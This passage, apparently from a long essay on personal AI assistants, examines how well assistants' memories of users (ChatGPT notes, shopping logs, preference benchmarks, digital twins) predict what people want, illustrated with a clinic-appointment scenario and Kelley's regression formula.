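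About half of the notes said something about the user's state of mind, and nearly three quarters of those recorded a preference, a wish or a goal. Seven percent contained the kinds of information that European law protects most strictly, and 61 percent of these, or about one note in 23, concerned health. Even so, 35 percent of the users had at least one such note, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. These shares are rough because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the notes into the legal categories. In a sample that the researchers also sorted by hand, its labels matched theirs about 74 percent of the time.

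ChatGPT also left a great deal out of its notes. Dash and colleagues trained other models to imitate its note-taking and concluded that notes on every message would have revealed even more sensitive information.

To check whether the notes matched what users had said, the researchers had GPT-4o compare each one with the conversation and the user's earlier notes. It judged that 77 percent stated or paraphrased something the user had written, 14 percent were logical inferences, 5 percent had weak support and 4 percent had none. Some of the notes it marked as unsupported were probably correct, because they came from uploaded files that it couldn't see. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana, which is a fair guess, but the user could have been asking for someone else.

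Dash and colleagues also report that 84 percent of the notes were directly grounded in what users wrote. But that figure is based on how many of a note's words appear in the user's text, and a note can reuse someone's words and still be wrong about that person. They compared the notes only with what users had typed, so they could not catch a note that recorded a user's joke as fact.

The assistant might have recorded the woman's remark as "User is not a morning person". A judge might well accept that inference, and the note would steer the assistant away from the eight o'clock slot. But the note would omit her reason, so the assistant could no longer tell that a taxi would solve the problem, or that the problem would end with the prescription. Later notes might also repeat the mistake. The overlap in wording rose from 70 to 84 percent when the comparison included notes from a user's earlier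 conversations, which Dash and colleagues take as a sign that old notes may influence new ones.

### From a note to an answer

Most tests of memory check only whether a system can recall a fact when asked. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested recall and use separately for the same facts. They gave 16 systems the conversation histories of 50 invented people and tested 20 preferences per person. For one person with a pollen allergy, the "know" test is the question "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The "act" test is a request, with no mention of allergies, for a spring picnic spot and a packing list. A separate model, GPT-5, judged whether the answer took the allergy into account better than an answer the tested model gave without any memory.

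Each preference appeared in three versions of the history. In one, the person talked about it directly. In another, it was a detail in some other task, such as an email in which the person mentions sneezing often and suggests meeting at a tea house instead of the park. In the last, the person never named it but kept mentioning related things, such as watery eyes on windy days.

Eleven of the sixteen systems recalled more than 90 percent of the preferences that people stated directly. When people mentioned a preference as a detail in another task, as the woman did with her tablets, the best system, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, recalled 56 percent and Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 49 percent. Both models recalled about 80 percent of the preferences that people never named, probably because the whole conversation was about the subject.

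The systems were worse at acting on preferences than at recalling them. Claude 4.6 Sonnet did best, acting on only about two thirds of the preferences it had recalled. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, acted on 16 percent. Adding Mem0, a program that extracts short facts from conversations and stores them, raised this to 55 percent. On average, the systems were worst at acting on preferences related to health, followed by those related to therapy and emotional life, which they recalled best.

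Feng and colleagues examined 722 cases in which the system with Mem0 recalled a preference but didn't act on it. Giving the model the conversation in which the preference had come up solved 31 percent of the cases, so in those the search had failed to find the right passage. Another 53 percent were solved only when the researchers stated the preference in a plain sentence, so the model had failed to work it out from the conversation. In the remaining 16 percent, the model didn't act even on the plain sentence. Where the preference had been a detail in another task, the model needed the plain sentence in 70 percent of the cases. So a note reading "too drowsy to drive before ten while on her current tablets" might serve the woman better than a perfect copy of her email.

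The exact figures may not carry over to the products people use, because the people in the tests were invented, GPT-5 both wrote much of the material and judged the answers, and every system with a separate memory ran on GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may do better. Feng and colleagues expect the gap between knowing and acting to be wider in real use, because real histories are messier. OpenAI's internal tests point to a similar gap. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026), the new system scored 82.8 percent for recalling facts and 71.3 percent for following preferences, up from 67.9 and 55.3 percent in 2025.

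Using what the assistant remembers doesn't always improve the answer, though. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had earlier put to ChatGPT. A model wrote one answer using their stored information and the other without it. When the researchers told the model to use this information where it was relevant, people preferred the answer with memory in 38.7 percent of comparisons and the one without in 41.9 percent. When the researchers told it to use personal details whenever possible, people preferred the answer without memory by 49.3 to 34.6 percent. People preferred the answer with memory only when the researchers told the model to use it sparingly, and then only by 43.3 to 40.6 percent.

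The results also depended on the model. Under the ordinary instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory by 48.1 to 36.5 percent, but they preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memory by 59.5 to 30.7 percent. The researchers had picked questions for which memory changed the answer substantially, so the study doesn't show how often memory matters in ordinary use. When ten of the people repeated their judgments three days later, they favored the same answer only 68 percent of the time.

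Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *LikeBench*, a test with simulated users. The model DeepSeek R1 scored 28 percent higher than Qwen3 on how much the users liked its answers, although Qwen3 remembered more than twice as many facts about each user and got more of them right. But a user may dislike an answer that serves her well. The woman might be irritated to hear about her tablets again and still need the reminder.

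In the model of the nurse's hour, a long file could raise *r*, the accuracy of the assistant's estimates for its user. But these results suggest that the gain depends at least as much on whether the assistant uses the right entry at the right time as on the file's length.

### Records built from shopping

An assistant with access to someone's purchases could also learn preferences the person never put into words. *BehaviorMem* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used logs from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, covering 1,194 users from February 2023 to June 2026. The logs recorded about 913,000 visits, including what people looked at, saved and bought. Different programs read each user's history in batches and wrote a profile, without knowing what questions it would be used to answer. A language model then used the profile to predict which kinds of products would seriously interest the person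 in the next batch, for example enough to buy something or put it in the cart. The choices included three wrong categories for every right one, so random guessing would find 25 percent of the right ones.

The researchers tested remembering and inferring separately. The "remember" test used categories the person had visited before, or new ones within a broad area where the person already shopped a lot. The "infer" test used categories in areas the person had barely looked at or never visited. With the researchers' own program, which stores facts about past behavior alongside inferred traits, the stronger of two models found 65.0 percent of the right categories in the first test and 48.3 percent in the second. A simple ranking of the categories the person had used most and most recently did just as well on the first test, with 65.2 percent, and somewhat worse on the second, with 44.1 percent.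 The raw recent history, with no profile, did best on both, with 69.4 and 48.4 percent. Mem0, which was designed for conversations, scored 44.4 and 42.1 percent.

A model with someone's shopping record can predict a good deal about what she will shop for next, but clever summaries of the record added little. Predictions were much less accurate outside the areas where she already shopped, which is where an assistant would have to guess at needs she has never expressed. Even there, the record may help less than it seems to, because a model that knew nothing about her could probably beat the 25 percent accuracy of random guessing by picking popular categories.

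The programs that remembered better didn't always infer better, either. With the weaker of the two models, a program called LightMem beat another called A-Mem on the first test, by 60.4 to 53.5 percent, but on the second it scored 42.2 percent to A-Mem's 44.2. The woman's assistant might have an excellent record of her past appointments and still be no better than a rival at telling what kind of care she needs next.

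The shopping logs don't record why people bought things. Someone who buys a walking stick may have hurt her knee, or her father may have hurt his. If she then bought a knee brace, the test would count either explanation as a correct prediction, but only her own injury would be a reason for her to see a doctor.

### What the record leaves out

Much of what matters about a person never reaches her assistant. The woman may discuss her illness with her sister and her tablets with her doctor, and mention neither to the assistant. She may use a temporary chat for anything embarrassing, or word her questions so that they reveal less. Dash and colleagues developed a tool that rewords questions in this way, turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about how to quit. The files of people with the most sensitive problems may therefore barely mention those problems. If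 an assistant took the absence of notes about her health as a sign that she was well, it would underestimate how much she needed the appointment, and the file would contain nothing to show the mistake.

An assistant also keeps its file by account, and more than one person may use an account. If the woman's husband uses hers to ask about exercises for a bad back, the assistant may record that she has a bad back. She could cause the same confusion by asking about her son's rash without saying whose it is. The problem is worse when a family shares a shopping account, because purchases come without explanation. Wang and colleagues' program is designed to infer a user's demographic traits, social relations, interests and current situation from the logs, so it would combine two adults and a child who share an account into a single customer profile. Gabriel and colleagues describe semi-personal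 assistants meant for several users, but an assistant meant for one person may also have several users, with no sign of it in the file.

Records also go out of date. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026) quotes the company as saying that ChatGPT's saved notes often became stale and could contradict one another. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has come home from Singapore asks for takeout and gets a list of places in Singapore. The newer system is supposed to update a note about a planned trip to say that the trip is in the past once it is over. Neowin reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, the score for accuracy over time rose from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent in 2026.

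Software can work out from a trip's dates when it is over, but people recover from illnesses, change their minds or fall out with friends without telling their assistants. Wang and colleagues' program doesn't delete a trait just because evidence for it has stopped appearing. If the trait belongs to a passing stage of life, such as having a baby in the house, the program can hide it from the profile until new purchases support it again. But the purchases might also have stopped because the family found a cheaper shop.

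Suppose the woman finished her tablets in May. She told her doctor but saw no reason to tell her assistant. In June, an assistant that acted on its record of her March remark would turn down Thursday at eight, although she could have come. It could have avoided the mistake by asking whether she still got drowsy in the mornings.

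## Inferring needs the user has not stated

If the woman's assistant knew only what she had told it, it would have little advantage over anyone else, because she could tell the receptionist the same things in a minute. The argument from knowledge is stronger for wants she has never put into words, which an assistant has to infer from what she chooses, what she turns down and how she reacts.

### From choices to wants

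*Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Ke, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who picks a salad and remarks that it fits her dietary needs and the other dishes don't. The others contained yogurt, cream cheese and grilled cheese, so she probably avoids dairy. Later she asks for an indulgent dessert. Three memory systems handled this request when the user had said she was lactose intolerant, but failed when they had only the remark about the salad. Even the correct inference that she avoids dairy leaves open whether she can eat a meringue, which contains egg but no dairy, because she might be lactose intolerant or vegan.

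Suppose that three times this year the clinic has offered the woman an early appointment with whichever doctor was free, and each time she waited longer to see Dr. Osei. She has never said why. She may care a lot about seeing the same doctor, or the later dates may just have suited her better. To use invented numbers, say that one patient in five cares a lot, and that these patients wait 80 percent of the time while others wait 40 percent. Before the assistant has seen any of her choices, the odds that she cares are 1 to 4. Each time she waits, the odds double, because waiting is twice as likely for a patient who cares. After three times they are 8 to 4, a probability of 67 percent. If she then takes an early appointment with another doctor, the probability drops to 40 percent, because patients who care would do that 20 percent of the time and others 60 percent.

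The assistant's records can improve this estimate. If all three early appointments were in the afternoon, when she usually has to work, she would have turned them down whoever the doctor was. Her choices are then no evidence about Dr. Osei, and the probability stays at 20 percent.

The result also depends on the starting figure. If only one patient in twenty of her age and background cares a lot about seeing the same doctor, the same three choices raise the probability to only 30 percent, and she would have to choose to wait five times before it passed one half. So even an assistant that reasons perfectly needs more evidence about people whose wants are unusual for their group.

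A language model doesn't normally do this arithmetic. It reads the history and produces an answer, and only tests can show how well it has weighed the evidence. Some software does keep a score. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a program to build user profiles from social-media logs for a test of assistants. The program guessed up to three things that a like or a lingering view might reveal about the user, then looked for support in the rest of the user's history. A deliberate action such as a like counted one point, and a passive sign such as a lingering view counted half a point. A lasting interest entered the profile only with 20 points of deliberate evidence or 50 points of passive evidence, such as a hundred lingering views. The program drew no conclusion from a single skipped post, because the user might have been busy.

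These users averaged more than 4,000 recorded events in 30 days. The woman may see a doctor four times a year, so an assistant that waited for that much evidence would never learn what kind of care she wants.

### PersonaMem-v2

An earlier test by the same group, *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), measured how well models infer what people want from their conversations. The researchers used GPT-5 to invent 1,000 people with more than 20,000 preferences between them. For each preference, GPT-5 wrote a short conversation in which the person used a chatbot for an everyday task, such as improving an email or translating a message, and revealed the preference in passing. The researchers joined each person's conversations into a history of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In a longer version, they added unrelated coding and mathematics to reach 128,000.

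At the end of the history, the person asks for something, and the model chooses among four reasonable replies, only one of which suits that person. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The researchers discarded about 70 percent of the questions they generated, including those a model could answer without the history, and kept 5,000 for the test.

They also sorted preferences by whether they fit a stereotype. GPT-5 wrote a preference for a given person, then guessed from the preference alone what sort of person would hold it. *SubtleMemory* (2026) reproduces one invented person's preferences. This person loves jollof rice and celebrates Nigerian holidays (fitting the stereotype), watches Nordic crime series (going against it) and solves crosswords (neutral).

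OpenAI's models at the time, including versions of GPT-5, chose the right reply in only 37 to 48 percent of cases. Across all the models tested, accuracy was 48.9 percent for preferences that fit a stereotype, 41.6 percent for neutral ones and 33.0 percent for those that went against one. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models relied on what is common in a group rather than on how the individual behaved.

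Some reliance on group averages is reasonable, as the example of Dr. Osei shows. But the researchers deliberately gave every person some unusual preferences, so averages are a worse guide in the test than in real life. The size of the gap may also depend on how GPT-5 classified stereotypes, and the researchers tested only OpenAI's models.

The gap matters because knowing a person individually helps most where she differs from people like her, and in those cases the models were only eight points better than chance. The surrogates had the same weakness with the patients who refused the stroke drug.

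Models were worst at telling the user's own preferences from other people's. They got 17.5 percent of these questions right, which is worse than guessing, though the results varied a lot. For example, if a woman asks for a vegetarian menu because her sister is coming to dinner, her assistant might assume that she is a vegetarian herself. Among the kinds of request, accuracy was lowest for physical health, at 32.9 percent, and highest for therapy, at 44.7 percent.

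Cutting the unrelated material from the history made no significant difference, so the models mainly had trouble interpreting the clues, not finding them. To help with this, the researchers trained a much smaller model to read a history in pieces of up to 5,000 tokens and rewrite a note of at most 2,048 tokens after each piece. The model then answered the question from the note alone and was rewarded for correct answers. It reached 55.2 percent, compared with 45.6 percent for GPT-5-Chat reading the whole history.

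The invented people in the training set were different from those in the test, so the model had learned a general skill of inferring things about people from scattered remarks. It could presumably do the same for a stranger, given a few of his remarks.

### How far later systems have moved

Several companies and research groups have since tried to beat these scores. *EverMemOS* (January 2026), which describes a memory program, reported 53.25 percent on about half of the questions. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reported the highest score in *Reglos*, a company's paper about its own product. They ran several systems on all 5,000 questions with two newer models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

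| What the model had to go on | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| The full history | 49.3 | 44.6 |
| Passages found by a plain search | 53.3 | 50.6 |
| The best rival memory program | 53.8 | 50.5 |
| Reglos | 67.7 | 62.1 |

With no information about the user, Qwen still chose the right reply 40 percent of the time, so newer models can guess some of the answers despite the filtering. Guessing is much easier when the possible replies are listed, and a real assistant has no such list. When Feng and colleagues asked models without any memory to name a user's preference, for example in dining, each got less than 3 percent right.

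Most of Reglos's lead comes from two kinds of question that test whether a model refrains from using information about the user. On questions involving sensitive information, Reglos scored 88.1 percent, against 42.9 to 47.6 percent for the other memory programs. On questions where the user had asked the chatbot to forget something, it scored 78.1 percent, against 61.3 percent for the best rival. On preferences that fit a stereotype, went against one or were neutral, it led by at most 3.5 points. Reglos gives the model explicit instructions about what not to use, and giving the other systems the same instructions raised their scores by 3 to 6 points. Yang and colleagues also developed Reglos on other users from the same test, which may have raised its scores.

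Ke and colleagues report a score of 62.9 percent for their system, compared with 55.2 percent for the original trained model. But their system gave open answers, while the 55.2 percent is a multiple-choice score. The original model scored 60.7 percent on open answers, so the real lead is probably about two points, if both groups judged answers in the same way.

Scores on this test have risen by more than ten points in a year, mostly because of improvements in discretion. Models are only a little better at working out what an unusual person wants.

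### Preferences in the wrong place

An assistant also has to know where a preference applies. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the profiles of ten invented users, each with five preferences about how the assistant should write, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. The models then wrote on the user's behalf to someone in a formal role, such as a tax official or a bank's loan officer. Three of the researchers separately judged which preferences suited each of 39 such tasks, and the test includes only cases where all three agreed.

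All ten models could list the user's preferences perfectly when asked, but they often applied them where they didn't belong. GPT-5.2 applied 41 percent of the preferences it should have held back, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro applied 86 percent. One letter to an insurance agent introduced its sender as "Rambo", and a model described a tenant's rental history in the style of a comedian. Models that applied more of the suitable preferences generally applied more of the unsuitable ones too, as though every preference applied in every context.

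Telling the models to use only suitable preferences cut Gemini 3 Pro's error rate from 86 to 13 percent and GPT-5.2's from 41 to 22 percent, with little loss elsewhere. These errors look easier to fix than the difficulty with unusual preferences, though the instruction didn't eliminate them. *PairPref* (2026) tests for them with pairs of situations, one that calls for a preference and one that doesn't, and checks whether a model gets both right, so a model that applied every preference in every situation would fail every pair.

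It is harder to tell where an inferred want applies, because the user has never said. A woman who chooses Dr. Osei for her prescriptions may still want whichever doctor is free when she has a fever.

### What a question adds

The assistant could ask her. Suppose the clinic offers Thursday with another doctor or the following Tuesday with Dr. Osei, and the option that suits her is worth 10 units and the other 4. If the assistant is 67 percent sure that she would rather wait, choosing Tuesday gives her 8 units on average. Asking first gives her 10, so the question is worth 2 units, minus the trouble of answering it. At 50 percent it would be worth 3 units, and at 95 percent only 0.3. An assistant that is confident but wrong about her preference would therefore skip the question when asking would help her most.

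A user's answer can also supply facts that no number of past choices would reveal. She might say that Dr. Osei knows about her mother's illness and that she doesn't want to explain it again. The assistant could then work out that she would happily see another doctor about a sprained wrist.

Yoon and colleagues, however, say that checking with the user is only a partial remedy and suits automated agents badly, because people expect them to finish a task on their own. The woman may be at work while the receptionist waits on the line. The assistant could ask before it calls, though that helps only if it remembers the answer. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether personal agents remember how a user wants to interact with them. Without memory, an agent picked the user's preferred way of acting in only 40.3 percent of the final trials.

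A person may also have no answer ready. If she has never thought about why she waits for Dr. Osei, the question may lead her to form a view. The people who trained an AI agent to make care decisions for them revised some of their preferences in this way.

### What she chooses and what is good for her

Suppose the woman has postponed a blood test four times. An assistant that learns from her choices would conclude that she doesn't want the test and stop suggesting dates. If a friend asked her about it when she had time to think, she might say she wished she had gone months ago. But whether the test would help her depends on her health, and her doctor may have ordered it out of habit.

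So what she chooses, what she would choose on reflection and what is good for her can all differ. PersonaMem-v2 counts a reply as right if it fits the preference in the person's history, so a high score shows that a model can predict what someone wants, but doesn't show whether getting it would be good for her. The profiles in PersonaMem-v3 also include "hidden personas", which are motives inferred from what people did online. But someone can linger over a post without being glad that it held her attention.

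Serving a preference can also do harm. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines models that remember that their user likes short answers. Even when this memory was buried in a long list of others, it made models more likely to omit information that mattered for a decision, by 17 percentage points for DeepSeek and 23 for Gemini. Facts about the user's background, such as dyslexia or having left school at 15, raised the omission rate by at most 8 points. If the woman likes brief messages, her assistant might tell her that it has booked the blood test for Thursday at eight and omit that she mustn't eat beforehand. She would presumably want to be told that despite her preference, but she has never had occasion to say so.

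The difference between wants and needs also affects the comparison between the two patients. Most of what the assistant knows about the woman is what she wants, while its guesses about the man come from general knowledge of which complaints get worse with waiting. If it weighed how much she wants a Thursday appointment against how much he medically needs one, it would be comparing different things. The model of the nurse's hour works only if *r* measures how well the assistant predicts the same kind of benefit for both patients.

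### Lang's Anchoring Problem

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, the philosopher Benjamin Lang (2025) asks which version of a person a personalized adviser should follow. Lang imagines an adviser that helps its user live better by her own standards. It keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wishes to be, and it advises her on how to become more like that person.

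In his example, a user asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered her. The adviser has recorded that she wants to be a vegetarian and reminds her of it, but she replies that those aren't her values. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may still hold the value and be disowning it because the dish smells good.

An adviser that keeps to the values a user started with ("drops anchor") may ignore a real change of heart, while one that accepts whatever she believes now ("chases the horizon") may help her make excuses. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between them the *Anchoring Problem*.

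Lang expects misunderstandings, the first explanation, to become rarer as the adviser collects more and better information. A user who is honest and knows herself well may also help the adviser tell a misunderstanding from a change of mind, by saying either that she never held the value or that she no longer does. But a person making excuses may say either thing too.

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects that in such a dispute the adviser could always point out that the user had felt differently on "132 prior occasions", which she might find hard to resist even if the adviser was wrong. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) agrees that she might, but replies that strong evidence should be hard to resist. She would take the same evidence just as seriously if it came from her own journal or from thirty friends and relatives.

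This is a good answer about her past. But the 132 occasions would look the same the day after a sincere conversion as on the day of a lapse. They are evidence that she used to hold the value, and they make a sudden change less likely, but they can't show that a change, if it has happened, doesn't count.

Lang's own solution is for the adviser to reason with the user. It would ask what she was thinking and feeling when it gave its advice, and why the value no longer seems right to her. The more abrupt and unexplained the change, the more explanation it would ask for. Guilt would suggest a lapse, and a feeling of distance from the old value would suggest a real change. Neither sign is conclusive. Huckleberry Finn felt guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, though he was right to help. Lang would have the adviser support the values the user has endorsed after thinking about them, unless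 she gives good reason to revise them, and leave its models unchanged when it can't tell a lapse from a real change.

That is a reasonable default, but whoever designs the adviser has to choose it, because the user's data doesn't determine it. Lang also agrees with Queloz that some choices are for the person to make. If she hasn't yet decided what kind of life she wants, there is no fact for the adviser to discover. His adviser also doesn't claim to know what is good for her. It tells her what she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wishes to be, even if that person is shallow.

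The same problem can arise at the clinic. Suppose the woman's file shows that she has always let sicker people go ahead of her, but this week she tells the assistant to get her the Thursday slot whoever else wants it. She may be frightened by a new symptom or tired of coming last, or the file may overstate a few polite gestures. If the assistant follows her past preferences and the other patient turns out to be sicker, it should let him have the slot. If it follows her current request, it should take the slot for her. A longer record of her generosity would make the assistant surer of how she used to behave, and under the first policy that would be a reason not to put her first.

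## What models know about people they have never met

The woman's assistant has no file on the other patient, but its language model learned from the writing of millions of people, many of whom have described being ill, missing work and waiting for a doctor. That gives it *population-level knowledge*, or knowledge of what people of a certain kind usually need or want. The assistant may have more of this than the receptionist, who has met only the clinic's own patients.

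This knowledge counts on the man's side of the comparison. It also affects what the assistant should believe about the woman, because a few notes about her are weak evidence, and the assistant has to fill the gaps with what it believes about people like her.

### Kelley's formula

The American statistician Truman Kelley gave a formula for combining evidence about one person with evidence about a group, which he applied to test scores. A pupil who scores far above the class average is probably good at the subject, but she probably also had some luck that day. The best guess at her ability therefore lies between her score and the average:

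estimate = reliability × individual signal + (1 − reliability) × group average

Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from real differences between them and not from chance. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, points out that every pupil's estimate is the average when reliability is 0 and her own score when it is 1.

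Suppose the clinic could rate how badly someone needs an early appointment from 0 to 100, and people who ask for one average 50. Based on her file alone, the woman would score 80. If the file contains one relevant complaint and has a reliability of 0.3, the assistant should estimate her need at 59 (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50). If the file is long and consistent, with a reliability of 0.8, the estimate is 74. So when the file is thin, the assistant's estimate should stay close to the average for people who ask.

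More evidence raises the reliability as long as each piece is independent. Ten complaints that averaged 80, each with a reliability of 0.3, would have a combined reliability of 0.81, and the estimate of her need would be 74. Ten complaints about the same bad week would raise the reliability much less.

The assistant has no signal for the man, so its estimate for him is 50, not 0. If the receptionist mentions that he sounded in pain, and the assistant treats this as a signal of 90 with a reliability of 0.2, its estimate for him rises to 58. That is almost as high as its estimate for the woman, which is based on a file with little information.

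A longer record can also lower the estimate of the woman's need. If her file suggests 20, a reliability of 0.8 puts her estimated need at 26, far below the man's. Unless an assistant's users are sicker than other people, good estimates of their need will be no higher on average than its estimates for strangers. Reliability is the square of *r*, the correlation in the model of the nurse's hour, so an *r* of 0.6 for the woman gives a reliability of only 0.36. Even with a year of records, the assistant's estimate should be closer to the average patient's need than to the need her file suggests.

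Brennan has reservations about the formula. It makes smaller errors overall than the raw scores do, but it is biased for individuals. Someone whose signal is well above average will tend to get an estimate that is too low. Each person also has a different estimate for each group he belongs to. If patients over seventy who ask for an early slot average 65, the man, who is 74, gets an estimate of 65 before anyone has said anything about him, which is higher than the woman's 59.

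As Wainer (2000) shows, two people with the same score get different estimates if their groups have different averages. Two patients with the same complaints could therefore get different places in the queue because of their age or neighborhood. Ranking them this way may be accurate on average, but the patient who has to wait could reasonably resent it.

### Predicting how groups will answer

The formula requires a group average, and language models are becoming a good source of such averages. A researcher can describe an imaginary person to a model, such as a 60-year-old Catholic woman in Ohio who votes Republican, and ask how she would answer a survey question. The answers from thousands of imaginary people form a "silicon sample". *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea to Argyle and colleagues, who found that answers to such prompts reproduced overall patterns in American political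 surveys. It also describes early criticism, including the finding that a model's answers change with the order and labels of the options.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures current models' error as the share of simulated answers that would have to move to another option to match the real survey. On opinion surveys, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and the researchers' own small model were all off by about 6 percent. They also got the direction of differences between groups right in 81 to 84 percent of cases, compared with 77 percent for a statistical model that used only demographic data. A model that predicted no differences would have scored 50 percent.

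Much of this accuracy doesn't depend on knowing anyone's group. On questions that the researchers had kept out of training, their model was off by 4.5 percent, compared with 5.6 percent when every group was given the national figure.

Models are less accurate about questions that few pollsters have asked. Morris, Leff and Enns report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that a simulation called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They published the report through a polling company, which has an interest in the answer. Still, the finding fits an argument cited in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) that a model which matches published survey totals may be estimating those totals directly rather than simulating the people surveyed.

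Predicting how people will react to something new is harder than predicting their opinions, but models do fairly well at this too. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate people who had received different messages, then compared the simulated groups. The predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and they held up for studies that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended. An earlier version by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects. Bickley, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4 estimated the effects at about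 twice their real size, and that combining its predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) reports similar success with economic programs. Its author gave models the plans that researchers had registered before their trials, then compared the models' forecasts with 3,068 results from 39 papers released after training ended. The forecasts were much more accurate than predictions of no effect or of the average effect found in other papers. A donor could use such forecasts to choose a program for people she has never met, at least if the program would help most of them in much the same way.

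To choose the right kind of help for a particular stranger, she would also have to know for whom each kind works. A text reminder, for example, may help forgetful patients and annoy the rest. Psychologists call this an interaction, because the effect of one thing depends on another. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. More training data may help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments, which brought its predictions for unseen studies 36 percent closer to the real spread of answers.

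### Simulating particular people

Researchers call a simulation a *digital twin* if the model also has a record of the individual it simulates. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes twins of more than 2,000 people, each of whom had answered over 500 questions. The twins predicted those people's other answers with 72 percent accuracy, which was 88 percent of the accuracy people achieved in reproducing their own answers when asked again. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the twins reproduced about half of the behavioral effects tested.

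These figures don't show how well a model would have done without the 500 answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* by inviting the same people to take part in 19 new studies and asking the twins the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a job. Accuracy was how close the twin's answer came to the person's, so answering 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, and a model given only 14 demographic facts about each person averaged 0.746. A model with no personal information averaged 0.734, while random answers scored 0.629.

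A model can score well in this way by always guessing near the middle. To test whether the twins could tell people apart, Peng and colleagues also correlated the predictions with the real answers across participants. The correlation was 0.197 for the twins, 0.145 with only demographic facts and 0.080 with no information about the person. The last figure is probably above zero because participants in different experimental groups saw different material. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which covers predicting personality from people's writing, similarly concludes that low average error alone is not evidence that a model has captured the individual. Many of the models it tested stayed close to the population average.

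Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, found that personal records helped much more. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their childhood, work, family and views. The participants also completed surveys and played games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with another player. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then answered as each person. The table shows the share of survey answers the model matched and its average error on the other tests.

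| What the prediction used | Survey answers matched | Error on personality (1–5 scale) | Error on money games (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most common or average answer | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Simulations built from demographic facts predicted people's answers hardly better than assuming that everyone gives the usual answer. They agreed with a simulation of nobody in particular 75 percent of the time and with the actual person only 61 percent of the time. Adding the interview and surveys closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic simulation's accuracy and the person's own consistency. But it didn't help with the money games, perhaps because what people say about their lives is a poor guide to how they behave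 when money is at stake. An assistant's notes may have the same limit, since they also consist largely of what its user has said.

Park and colleagues probably got better results partly because their records were more closely related to the questions. Their model had a person's answers to other parts of the same survey. They removed overlapping questions, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one scored question in ten and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, and the twins' 500 answers had little to do with many of them. Shopping logs, too, were most useful in the areas where people already shopped.

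Park and colleagues also repeated the test after removing a random 80 percent of each interview. The simulation then matched 67.1 percent of the survey answers, compared with 69.4 percent for the full interview. So about 24 minutes of interview gave roughly three quarters of the benefit of two hours. This favors the stranger, because the first few facts about him may be worth more than another month of records about the user.

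### Whom the averages misdescribe

A model's knowledge of a stranger's group is much less useful if the model is wrong about the group or the stranger is unlike the rest of it. *Population Fidelity* (2026) reviews research showing that models come close to the average answer but miss much of the range of opinion within a population, and flatten the views of smaller countries and subgroups. Pew Research Center, which has tried simulating opinions with AI, reports that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups, understate disagreement and represent Republicans less well than Democrats. In Park and colleagues' study, answers simulated from demographic facts varied only 70 percent as much as the real ones, compared with 87 percent for answers simulated with the interviews and surveys.

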